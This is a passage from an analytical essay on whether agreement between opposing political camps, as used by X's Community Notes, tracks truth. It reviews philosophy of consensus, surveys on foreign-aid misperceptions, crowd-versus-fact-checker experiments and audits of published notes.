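In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013), the philosopher of science Boaz Miller argues that an outsider can justifiably infer from researchers' agreement that a claim is true only if shared knowledge best explains the agreement. The outsider must rule out luck, a shared bias, and different biases that happen to favour the same falsehood. The researchers may also have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, for instance, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

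Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree, that together make knowledge the most likely explanation for agreement. They concern scientists rather than the public, but they show what a count of raters leaves out.

The first condition, social calibration, requires the parties to use the same standards of evidence and mean the same thing by what they agree on. Miller cites the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, whose final document may have won broad support only because terms such as "reproductive rights" could be read in different ways. He contrasts a real consensus with an accidental one, in which people reach the same answer separately and for their own reasons. The standard example is a set of replies to an opinion poll.

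Raters on Community Notes look more like poll respondents than like a scientific community. They tick reasons from a shared list, which is a modest step towards calibration, but two raters can still call the same note helpful for different reasons.

The second condition is that varied lines of evidence all appear to support the conclusion. Miller reaches it through a debate about independence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a second person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, a comparison known as the likelihood ratio. A thousand followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add no weight to the guru's opinion. Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, applied the test to groups, arguing that knowledge is the best explanation when a large group agrees without coercion and its members share no other trait,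 such as an ideology or an interest, that could explain the agreement.

Tucker's test is close to the reasoning behind bridging, so an objection to the test may also apply to bridging. Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, had argued that scientific consensus often forms when unrelated biases coincide. Tucker thought such coincidences too unlikely to be a good general explanation. Miller sides with Solomon and gives a medical example. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. The bacterial theory was correct, but several separate influences worked against it. A prominent researcher had published an apparent refutation in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little interest in replacing continuous treatment with patented antacids with a single course of antibiotics.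 In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and then curing himself. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

Tucker's argument is stronger when there are many groups, each with its own bias. If each of ten groups has a 70% chance of accepting a claim because of a separate bias, all ten will do so only about 3% of the time. With two groups, the figure is 49%. Cross-partisan agreement usually involves only two broad camps, so coincidence is more likely than it would be with many groups. Miller adds that real consensus allows some dissent, which makes coincidence more likely still. Bridging also allows dissent, since a note can pass without every rater's support.

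Miller therefore asks directly whether people used different evidence, rather than assuming that different people must have. By this test, two camps that read the same note and follow the same link share one line of evidence. The published note on the Air Force One rumour cited a single fact-check by a news agency. Agreement about the note may show that both camps found the agency credible on that occasion, which is worth knowing, but their ratings were not separate investigations of what happened on the plane.

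The third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several types of study that seem to confirm each other. An outsider who learns that tobacco companies paid for all the studies should stop trusting the consensus, however varied the evidence looks. Social diversity helps guard against unknown influences as well as known ones, much as random assignment does in a clinical trial.

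Bridging guarantees that the raters who agree differ on one dimension, the one that best explains past disagreements in ratings. This helps when the likely source of error is partisanship. It protects much less against other sources of error, such as a financial interest, a lack of technical knowledge or a national blind spot, because people at both ends of that dimension may share them.

### A mistake that both American parties make

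Opposed camps can share a mistaken belief for decades, as they have about US foreign aid.

Foreign aid has historically taken up about 1% of the federal budget, but its share has recently fallen. In fiscal 2025 the United States spent $47.3 billion on it, more than $24 billion less than the year before (DeSilver, 2026, *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration*). That is roughly 0.7% of total federal spending, which was about $7 trillion.

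Most Americans think foreign aid takes up a far larger share of the federal budget than it does. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 86% of adults overestimate the share and that the average guess is 26%. Only 11% gave the correct answer of 1% or less, while 54% guessed more than 10%. The misperception persisted after the 2025 cuts: in June 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) reported that only 31% of respondents put the share before the cuts at under 5%. Another 35% put it at 20% or more, and 8% thought it was over half the budget.

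Surveys going back to 1963 show majorities of both Republicans and Democrats wrongly placing foreign aid above 10% of the budget, according to the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University. The pattern holds across surveys that offered different response options, so the wording of one question is unlikely to explain it.

In a February 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, most respondents estimated that at least 20% of the budget goes to foreign aid. Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid* reports that when respondents were asked what the share should be, the median answer was 5% among Republicans and 10% among Democrats. A Republican who wants to cut aid to 5% is unknowingly asking for about five times the historical level.

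Condorcet's theorem implies that when independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose panel members vote independently on whether foreign aid exceeds 10% of the budget, each with a 46% chance of answering correctly, in line with KFF's figures. The majority on a 101-person panel is right about 21% of the time, and the majority on a 1,001-person panel is right less than 1% of the time. Giving each party half the seats would not help if most members of both parties make the same mistake.

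These survey results may not apply directly to Community Notes, because the surveys asked people to guess without any evidence, whereas a note normally cites a source. People also seem willing to accept the correct figure when they hear it. In KFF's poll, the share of adults who said the country was spending too much on foreign aid fell from 58% to 34% after they heard that aid was about 1% of the budget, and the shift was similar across the parties. If raters respond the same way to a well-sourced note, many will endorse the truth even though they began with the wrong belief.

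Opposed groups therefore clearly share an error about foreign aid, but it is only a weak example of an error they refuse to give up. The error is most dangerous to a method that asks people what they already think. It can also mislead a rating system when a false note repeats the common belief, because raters have little reason to check the source of a note that doesn't surprise them.

### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

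One proposed remedy uses people's knowledge of each other's mistakes. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for the right answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% say yes and predict on average that 75% of people will agree with them. The other 35% know about Harrisburg. They also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is then about 73%, and the actual figure is 65%. "No" is more popular than people expected, at 35% instead of 27%,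 so the method picks "no" and gets the answer right. (The percentages here are invented.)

The theory behind this requires an answer to attract more people when it is true than when it is false, even if the majority is wrong. If people know roughly how many others would choose the answer in each case, but are unsure which case they are in, their predictions will fall between the two numbers. More people will then choose the true answer than predicted.

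Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and estimates of artwork prices. It made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, which is a useful improvement but still leaves most of the errors. None of these subjects divides people by party.

For foreign aid, the method depends on people who know the truth also knowing that others don't, which the surveys described above did not measure. Suppose that 54% of people say aid exceeds 10% of the budget and predict that 70% will say the same. If the other 46% realise how common this belief is and predict 55%, the average prediction is 63%. The false answer is less popular than predicted, so the method correctly rejects it. But if the better-informed group assumes that most people know what it knows and predicts only 30%, the average falls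 to about 52%. The false answer is then more popular than predicted, so the method selects it.

The method can also promote fringe beliefs that a majority vote would reject. Suppose 10% of people accept a false conspiracy theory and predict that 20% will accept it. The other 90% have barely heard of it and predict 3%. The average prediction is about 5%, so the theory is twice as popular as expected and the method selects it. A group could produce this result on purpose by endorsing a claim while predicting that hardly anyone else will.

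A platform could guard against some false beliefs by requiring an answer to be surprisingly popular, meaning more common than people predict, within each camp separately. This would filter out a false belief that spreads through only one camp, but not one that a few people hold on both sides and whose popularity nearly everyone else underestimates.

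## How do politically balanced crowds compare with fact-checkers?

Ratings alone can't show whether two political camps agree because a claim is true or because they share a mistake. To find out, researchers give the same items to laypeople and professional fact-checkers and measure how closely their judgements match. In these experiments, they mostly average the ratings of politically balanced crowds. Researchers collected the data for the best-known experiments around 2020, before people could ask a chatbot to check a story.

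### From publishers to articles

In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news outlets, which included mainstream media, hyperpartisan websites and sites that publish invented stories. With the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both trusted them more than the other two kinds of outlet. MIT News reported that crowds would probably be better at demoting false stories than at agreeing on the best sources.

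A rating for a publisher is a crude guide to any one article, since the same outlet can publish both good and bad work. Allen, Arechar and colleagues therefore tested individual articles in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). Facebook gave them 796 links that its software had flagged because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to mislead or were spreading widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening lines, then randomly selected 207 of the rest.

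In February 2020, researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant rated 20 of 207 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half of the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three freelance fact-checkers researched all 207 articles and rated them on the same scales.

The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. When laypeople saw the publisher's name, the average rating from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. Given one true article and one that was not true, a panel of 26 would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

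Individual participants often misjudged headlines, so the good results came from averaging. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of Democrats alone did not do significantly better than a balanced one.

### A fairer comparison with one fact-checker

Allen and colleagues scored the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, but scored each fact-checker against only one other. An average is easier to match than one person's ratings because some of the individual errors cancel out. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) noticed this mismatch in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. They point to an appendix in which Allen and colleagues also scored the crowd against single fact-checkers, and the crowd did slightly worse than a fact-checker.

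A short calculation gives the approximate size of the difference. If three fact-checkers' ratings vary equally and have an average correlation of r with each other, the crowd's average correlation with one of them is:

correlation with one = correlation with the average of three × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

With r = 0.62, the square root is 0.86, and multiplying the crowd's 0.66 by it gives about 0.57. The fair comparison is 0.57 for 22 laypeople and 0.62 for one fact-checker. The laypeople came close to matching the fact-checker, which is a good result given that they spent about half a minute on each headline.

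### Fresh stories from unreliable publishers

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test. Each day for 39 days, the researchers took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sources: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear slant. About 90 American adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles and used the fact-checkers' most common answer as the reference standard.

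*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that balanced crowds and randomly chosen crowds both matched the standard less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning models trained on the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

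The gap between crowds and fact-checkers is uncertain because the samples were small. Resnick and colleagues compare an accuracy of 62% for the crowd with 69% for a fact-checker. They calculate that with 135 articles, a true accuracy of 65% could easily come out eight points higher or lower by chance. The benchmark also relied on the votes of a small panel of fact-checkers, so one or two unusual judges could have shifted it.

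Still, Sanderson and Tucker give good reasons to expect a real difference. Their articles all came from publishers known for false stories, while Facebook's list included articles from mainstream outlets, which the public finds easier to judge. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established by the time anyone rated them. Sanderson and Tucker also gave their raters the full article instead of the headline and opening lines, which may also affect people's judgement.

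Resnick and colleagues later had new raters judge 98 of the low-quality articles from the same collection, weeks or months after publication. This time, groups of 19 or more laypeople did better than a panel of three journalists. The type of article therefore can't fully explain the earlier result, and the lack of published corrections in the first few days may well have hurt the original crowd. However, *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) found that crowd workers, who also had to supply evidence, accurately judged recent statements about COVID-19.

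For a platform, the result on new stories matters more than the result on old ones, because there may not yet be a fact-check for a layperson to find.

### What happens when raters look for evidence

The experiment by Resnick and colleagues is the most informative of the group because it varied how much work the raters did. In March 2020 they collected ratings of 368 articles taken from the collections used in the two earlier studies. In each of three conditions, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7. In the first condition, raters only opened the article. In the second, they also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. In the third, they reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted, including the most popular link among liberals and the most popular among conservatives.

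Four experienced journalists researched and rated the same articles. To keep the comparison fair, the study scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well it predicted the ratings of one journalist outside the panel.

| What raters did | Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | Laypeople needed to match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the article | 0.82 | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
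| Searched for evidence | 0.88 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviewed other people's links | 0.90 | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Looking at evidence improved every outcome the researchers measured. It brought liberals and conservatives closer to each other and to the journalists. But some of the benefit may come from who took part. The search task had harder instructions, and only 28% of the people assigned to it qualified, compared with 41% of those who only had to open the article. Those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

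The last two rows of the table show that liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed the same links, but that panels of five or more matched the journalists better when people searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led raters into the same errors, which is the common-cause problem from the jury theorems. A platform that increased cross-partisan agreement by showing everyone the same sources could therefore make their ratings less accurate.

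Community Notes is closer to the condition with shared links, because everyone who rates a note sees the same source and X does not require them to search further.

Political articles were harder to judge. On the 109 political articles from Facebook's list, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.69 when raters only opened the article and 0.81 when they searched. Even when they searched, 54 laypeople could not match three journalists on these articles, although 16 could match two. The sample is small, so the shortfall may be partly due to chance.

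### Politicians' claims and visible party labels

Politicians' statements usually carry a party label, while news articles often have no obvious one. In *Political Lie Detection*, Woon (2017) tested what difference the label makes, using 70 real statements, half by Democrats and half by Republicans, and PolitiFact's ratings as the standard. In three waves of 184, 221 and 791 people, some participants saw only the statement, while others also saw the speaker's name, party and office.

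Individual judgements were poor. When people rated statements on the false side of PolitiFact's scale, 41% of their ratings were "false" and 40% were "true", with the rest unsure. They did better on the true side, where 59% of ratings were "true" and 24% were "false". The average ratings still followed PolitiFact's scale. On a scale from −1 (everyone calls the statement false) to +1 (everyone calls it true), unlabelled statements that PolitiFact rated "True" averaged 0.62 in the first wave, and those rated "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating, averaged −0.32.

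In the first two waves, naming the speaker roughly doubled the partisan gap in perceived truth. People rated statements by their own side's politicians 0.53 to 0.59 higher than statements by the other side's. They rated the statements PolitiFact scored highest only about 0.9 to 1.0 above those it scored lowest, so the partisan gap was more than half as large as the gap between true statements and blatant falsehoods.

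Even so, the labels barely weakened the link between a statement's truth and its average rating, except for very polarising speakers. Supporters became more generous and opponents more suspicious, but these shifts mostly cancel out in a balanced panel's average. They would not cancel out under a rule requiring both parties to accept a statement, because the suspicious party could block it.

Party labels can also affect how well people work together. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had 432 people write notes on political posts, first alone and then in pairs. Only some pairs knew each other's party. Experts rated the joint notes more helpful than the individual notes, by 0.76 points on a 0-to-10 scale when party was hidden but only 0.16 points when it was visible. Among ordinary Democratic and Republican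 raters, the gain disappeared when party was visible.

Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. But a second try doesn't explain why the gain was larger when labels were hidden, since the order was the same in both conditions. On Republican posts, mixed pairs improved their notes more than pairs of Republicans did, but the make-up of the pair made no clear difference on Democratic posts. The experiment measured helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether the better notes were also more accurate.

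### Does accuracy require contact with the other side?

Two other experiments give conflicting results. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, asked people factual questions that tend to split the parties, showed them estimates from peers who shared their politics, and let them answer again. People's answers became more accurate and the two parties' answers moved closer together, although many theories of polarisation predict that such like-minded groups will become more extreme and less accurate.

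In *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians*, Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues (2023) recruited 180 Argentinians who clearly supported one of the country's two main political camps. Participants judged 20 statements by politicians as true or false, and at first about 12 of their answers matched the verdicts of the fact-checking agency Chequeado. Some then discussed their disagreements with a supporter of the other camp, some with a supporter of their own, and a control group discussed nothing. Only people paired with an opponent improved more than the control group. A second experiment, in which 240 people received feedback from others, had the same result.

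Both findings could be correct because the tasks differed. Becker and colleagues' participants saw estimates from several people, which can show someone that their own guess is extreme. Participants in the first experiment in Argentina discussed a yes-or-no question with one person, and a partner from the same camp may have had little new to offer. Becker and colleagues' result still shows that a group can become more accurate without agreement from its opponents.

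### When raters choose what to check

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the items, but contributors to Community Notes choose their own and could spend their time attacking the other side. In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues tested this with 2,380 Americans in late 2022. Participants scrolled through a feed of true, false and entertainment headlines and could flag any they thought false, with a written explanation. The researchers also analysed data from Community Notes.

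More politically motivated people flagged more items and showed more political bias in what they flagged. But they were at least as good as less motivated people at flagging false items rather than true ones. Martel and colleagues explain this by treating partisanship and the wish to be accurate as separate motives. Partisans have both motives to flag a false headline that hurts their own side, so they flag those headlines most.

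If that is right, partisans do useful work by policing each other's falsehoods, and a flag from one side only can be good evidence.

Incentives also differ between the laboratory and the platform. Allen and colleagues deliberately paid no bonus for matching the fact-checkers. Since September 2022, Community Notes has let contributors write notes only if their ratings match the final verdict often enough. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after that change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how they rated a note and how well its viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

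Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, but some raters may have become fairer, as may also have happened after the earlier switch to bridging. If raters are guessing what the crowd will decide, their agreement provides less independent information than the same amount of agreement in an experiment.

### What newer studies have added

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended this work more than repeated it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, compares crowd workers' scores with verdicts from PolitiFact and the Australian fact-checker RMIT ABC Fact Check. The median crowd score rose with the professional rating, as in the older studies. In *Trust the crowd*, Vu and Saling (2026) showed 102 people fact-checks from experts or from a crowd, and both kinds reduced confidence in misinformation. This result suggests that crowd fact-checks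 can persuade people, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

The claim that a small balanced crowd can match fact-checkers on contested political news still rests largely on a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, which Andreou and Sirivianos cited for it in September 2026. A new replication would need recent articles and a fair benchmark. It would also need to consider Resnick and colleagues' warning that if platforms rely on crowds that search for evidence, people who spread false stories can plant supporting evidence for those crowds to find.

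### How often fact-checkers agree with one another

All these scores depend on the professional fact-checkers whose ratings serve as the standard. In the study by Allen and colleagues, three fact-checkers could call an article true, misleading or false, or say that they couldn't tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of articles, two agreed for 42.0%, and all three differed for 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings correlated at an average of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones.

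Other comparisons give similar figures. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, the four journalists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.65 with each other. Allen and colleagues cite one study that found a correlation of 0.66 between the scores of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, and another that found agreement as low as 0.47 between well-known organisations.

Much of this disagreement is about degree. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and The Washington Post treated statements by Donald Trump during his first presidency. The Post had checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact had. The two outlets agreed only moderately on how deceptive the statements were, but almost completely on the basic verdict. Such agreement is easier to reach on statements that fact-checkers already suspect are false than on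 a random mix of true and false ones.

Because fact-checkers disagree with one another, even an excellent crowd can't be expected to correlate perfectly with their ratings. Suppose that each fact-checker's rating combines a view common to the profession with independent personal error. If the correlation between any two fact-checkers is 0.62, a judge who matched the common view perfectly would have a correlation of √0.62, or 0.79, with one fact-checker and 0.91 with the average of three.

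Dividing the crowd's 0.66 by the ceiling of 0.91 corrects for noise and gives a correlation of 0.72 with the fact-checkers' common view, compared with 0.79 for a single fact-checker. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, 18 laypeople who searched for evidence had a correlation of 0.74 with a single journalist. The same correction gives them a correlation of 0.92 with the journalists' common view, compared with 0.81 for one journalist. A well-run panel can therefore predict what journalists in general would conclude better than a journalist chosen at random.

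The conclusion that journalists in general would reach may still be wrong. If professional fact-checkers share a bias, a crowd with the same bias will score better than a more accurate one, and adding more fact-checkers won't reveal the bias. Resnick and colleagues found that seven liberals who searched for evidence matched three journalists, while 18 conservatives who did so failed to match two. They write that their data can't show whether this is because the liberals knew more or because they shared the journalists' politics.

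How well a crowd appears to perform also depends on which experts it is compared with. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study in which the public's credibility ratings followed those of journalism experts more closely than those of scientists. A crowd's ratings of scientific claims could therefore agree well with journalists' verdicts but less well with those of scientists in the field.

### Why averaging is different from requiring agreement

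Most of these experiments test averages, and a small piece of algebra shows what changes when both sides must agree instead. Let D be the average rating from Democrats and R the average from Republicans. If a statement passes only when each side's average reaches some line, the lower of the two decides the outcome, and:

lower of D and R = (D + R) / 2 − |D − R| / 2

Requiring agreement is equivalent to taking the balanced average and subtracting half the gap between the parties' ratings. This penalty depends only on how divisive the statement is, so it lowers the scores of true and false statements alike. The table applies both rules to five invented headlines, rated for accuracy from 1 to 7, with a passing score of 4.

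| Headline | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower of the two | Average rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, with no partisan slant | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| True, embarrassing to Republicans | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Accepts | Rejects |
| False, embarrassing to Democrats | 2 | 5.5 | 3.75 | 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| False but very convincing, embarrassing to Democrats | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Accepts | Rejects |
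| False, but believed by both parties | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Accepts | Accepts |

Averaging both parties' ratings can keep a true headline that embarrasses Republicans, but it can also let through a convincing falsehood about Democrats. Requiring the parties to agree would reject both headlines. Neither rule catches a mistake that both parties share. Requiring agreement should therefore improve precision when one-sided falsehoods are common and reduce coverage when one-sided truths are common. We can't tell from the experiments on averages which effect is larger.

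The height of the passing threshold also matters. In the earlier simplified example of matrix factorisation, Community Notes averages approval across the two camps, and the threshold of 0.40 amounts to an average of 90%. A note can reach that average only if at least 80% of each camp approves, so the high threshold makes the average a test of agreement. With a threshold of 60%, a note could pass with approval from everyone in one camp and only a fifth of the other.

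Allen and colleagues' best cut-off for calling an article true was only slightly above the middle of their scale. The crowd ranked a true article above an untrue one 86% of the time, but that figure covers the whole range of ratings. It doesn't measure the share of true articles among the few that would pass a much stricter cut-off.

The correlations between liberals' and conservatives' ratings give some idea of how many items a requirement for agreement would lose. Suppose that each side accepts the half of the articles it finds most accurate and that the ratings follow a bell curve. The two sides would then disagree on a share of articles equal to arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between their ratings. For political articles that raters only opened, ρ was 0.69, which gives a share of about 26%. For political articles on which they searched for evidence, ρ was 0.81, which gives about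 20%. For non-political articles with shared links, ρ was 0.98, which gives about 6%. Requiring agreement would therefore rarely change the verdict on ordinary news and would change it most often on politics.

These estimates assume that each side sets its own cutoff. If both had to use the same cutoff, they could disagree more often, because a correlation doesn't measure whether one side rates every article more harshly than the other.

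To measure how well cross-party agreement tracks truth, researchers would have to record whether each party's panel accepted each article, then calculate the precision and coverage of the articles that both accepted. No controlled study appears to have reported this calculation. Others could attempt it with the data Allen and colleagues have published, which contain about 109 lay ratings per article. But with only 207 articles, few would be truths that one party rejects or falsehoods that both accept, which are the cases that matter most.

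## How accurate are the notes that win agreement?

Checking published notes is the most direct way to measure the precision of cross-partisan agreement outside the laboratory. In the best-known check, reviewers found almost no errors in notes about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Medical reviewers and vaccine notes

In 2024 a team led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego published a study of these notes in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, the team started with 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, found 657 that addressed COVID-19 vaccination, and drew 205 of those at random. Evaluators working with an infectious-disease physician and virologist judged each sampled note's accuracy and the credibility of its sources.

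The evaluators rated 200 of the 205 notes (97.5%) entirely accurate, four (2%) partially accurate and one (0.5%) inaccurate. "Partially accurate" meant that a note addressed conclusions scientists still debate. Given the sample size, the true share of entirely accurate notes is probably between 94% and 99%. The evaluators also applied the standard consistently, since CIDRAP reports that they agreed on accuracy for 96% of notes before settling their differences.

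The sources were more mixed in quality. Of the notes, 49% cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets or fact-checkers, and 7% relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids.

An accurate note may also leave part of a post unanswered. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a post, viewed 18.4 million times, that claimed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had admitted that Pfizer's vaccine causes blood clots. The note cited a literature review that found no strong evidence of a link between the vaccines and clots, but it did not address whether the FDA had admitted anything.

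The vaccine study's sample probably contained only published notes. UC San Diego and The Washington Times both describe the notes as attached to posts, which UC San Diego says averaged about a million views. The study's total of 45,783 notes is also far too small to be every note that contributors wrote in its 12 months. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* uses a dataset of 437,396 notes from about 20 months that include those 12, which at an even pace is about 260,000 notes a year.

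If the study graded only published notes, it has no baseline for measuring how much the agreement rule contributed to their accuracy. People who write notes about vaccines may usually get the facts right anyway. To find out, reviewers would have to grade unpublished vaccine notes too.

The result is also hard to extend to politics. Most of the notes concerned alleged side effects (51%) or conspiracy theories (37%), and contributors could check both against a large medical literature. Ayers told The Washington Times that notes may work better on "obvious misinformation" in medical posts than on more debatable political posts, and his team did not examine posts about elections. There may be no settled literature for checking a claim about last night's vote count or the number of people crossing a border. No comparable expert audit of published notes on elections or immigration appears to exist,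 so the 97.5% figure should not be applied to them.

### Do the cited sources support the notes?

Even on health, a different test gives a lower figure. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 634 English-language health notes that raters had found helpful and 634 that they had found not helpful, all with usable links. GPT-4.1, a language model, checked whether each note's source was relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note represented the source faithfully.

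Among the helpful notes, 89% passed the first check and 75% passed both. Among the unhelpful ones, 71% passed the first and 44% passed both. The gap between 75% and 44% suggests that the crowd's verdicts partly reflect how well notes use their sources. But the study compares only the two extremes, excluding the about 88% of health notes that never leave "Needs More Ratings".

A note can be true even if the source it cites doesn't support it. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned that 90% of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. Raters found the note on this post helpful, although it linked to an association page about heart-disease risk that does not mention COVID-19 vaccines. A note rejecting the claim would be correct, but readers couldn't confirm it from that page.

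Other failures were more serious. Two experts examined 89 helpful notes that cited relevant sources but that the model had marked as unfaithful to those sources. Some notes made claims their sources did not support, some distorted the sources or quoted them selectively, and some drew broader conclusions than the evidence allowed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Their data show that raters approve poorly supported notes, but this may be because raters do not open the links. The researchers did not test the effect of fluency by varying how fluent the notes were.

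The 75% and 97.5% figures are compatible because the first measures how often notes matched their links and the second measures how often notes were true. Contributors can know the right answer but cite a weak source, so the conclusion of a published health note seems more trustworthy than its citation.

### Comparing notes with other verdicts on the same posts

Outside health, researchers have mostly compared notes with someone else's verdict on the same post. In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) matched Birdwatch notes with professional fact-checks and found 2,208 tweets that apparently had both. They report that the crowd was comparable to experts in most settings but gave inconsistent results on some topics. The crowd's judgements of source quality were also noticeably biased on some political topics.

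These results do not cover notes selected by bridging, since the data end in September 2021, five months before Twitter introduced it. The matching is also doubtful. Paid workers linked 41% of 5,322 candidate tweets to a fact-check, but the researchers found a genuine match for only 15% of the 500 closest candidates when they checked those, so many of the 2,208 pairs may concern different claims.

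*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared notes with the fact-checks that users link to when replying to a post, a practice called "snoping". On tweets that had both, the majority verdict of the note writers matched that of the linked fact-checks 80.2% of the time. Where a tweet had several notes, an average of 83.1% of them agreed with the majority, so note writers matched the fact-checks almost as often as each other.

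But this comparison includes notes that never won agreement, and 80% is easy to reach if both groups call nearly everything misleading. Two groups that each called a random 90% of tweets misleading would agree 82% of the time. The researchers found much higher agreement on tweets considered misleading than on tweets considered not misleading.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) isolates displayed notes, though its standard for accuracy is the verdicts of Grok, X's AI assistant. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true. Wack and Warren collected such requests from January and February 2026 and looked for notes on the same posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so a displayed note on a post that Grok judged true is a possible error. The table converts the study's percentages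 into approximate numbers of posts.

| | Grok judged false | Grok judged true | Share judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts with a clear verdict | 9,250 | 9,790 | 49% |
| Posts on which someone wrote a note calling them misleading | 2,350 | 980 | 71% |
| Posts displaying such a note | 650 | 150 | 81% |

Contributors' choice of posts raises the share judged false by 22 percentage points, and the rating process adds another 10, so by this standard more of the precision comes from what people choose to write about than from the agreement rule. Among posts that had a note written calling them misleading, 27.5% of those Grok judged false eventually displayed such a note, compared with 15.5% of those it judged true. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, well below the 7.1 in the earlier invented example of two discerning camps.

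The 81% and 1.8 figures probably understate how well raters do. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. That leaves roughly 12% of displayed notes in conflict with Grok.

Grok also makes mistakes. Wack and Warren cite a study of 188 posts in which an earlier version agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). If Grok is right about 85% of posts and its mistakes are unrelated to the notes, then notes that are right 95% of the time would match Grok on about 82% of posts, close to the observed figure. The data are therefore consistent with high precision, but they are equally consistent with lower precision if Grok is right about more than 85% of posts.

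Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 showed it before the first request to Grok, so Grok can rarely have copied a displayed note. Contributors could have copied Grok, however, because the median note came half an hour after the request.

In every subject Wack and Warren examined, including politics, crime, war and health, displayed notes were more common on posts judged false. They did not treat immigration as a separate category.

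### How much do notes borrow from fact-checkers?

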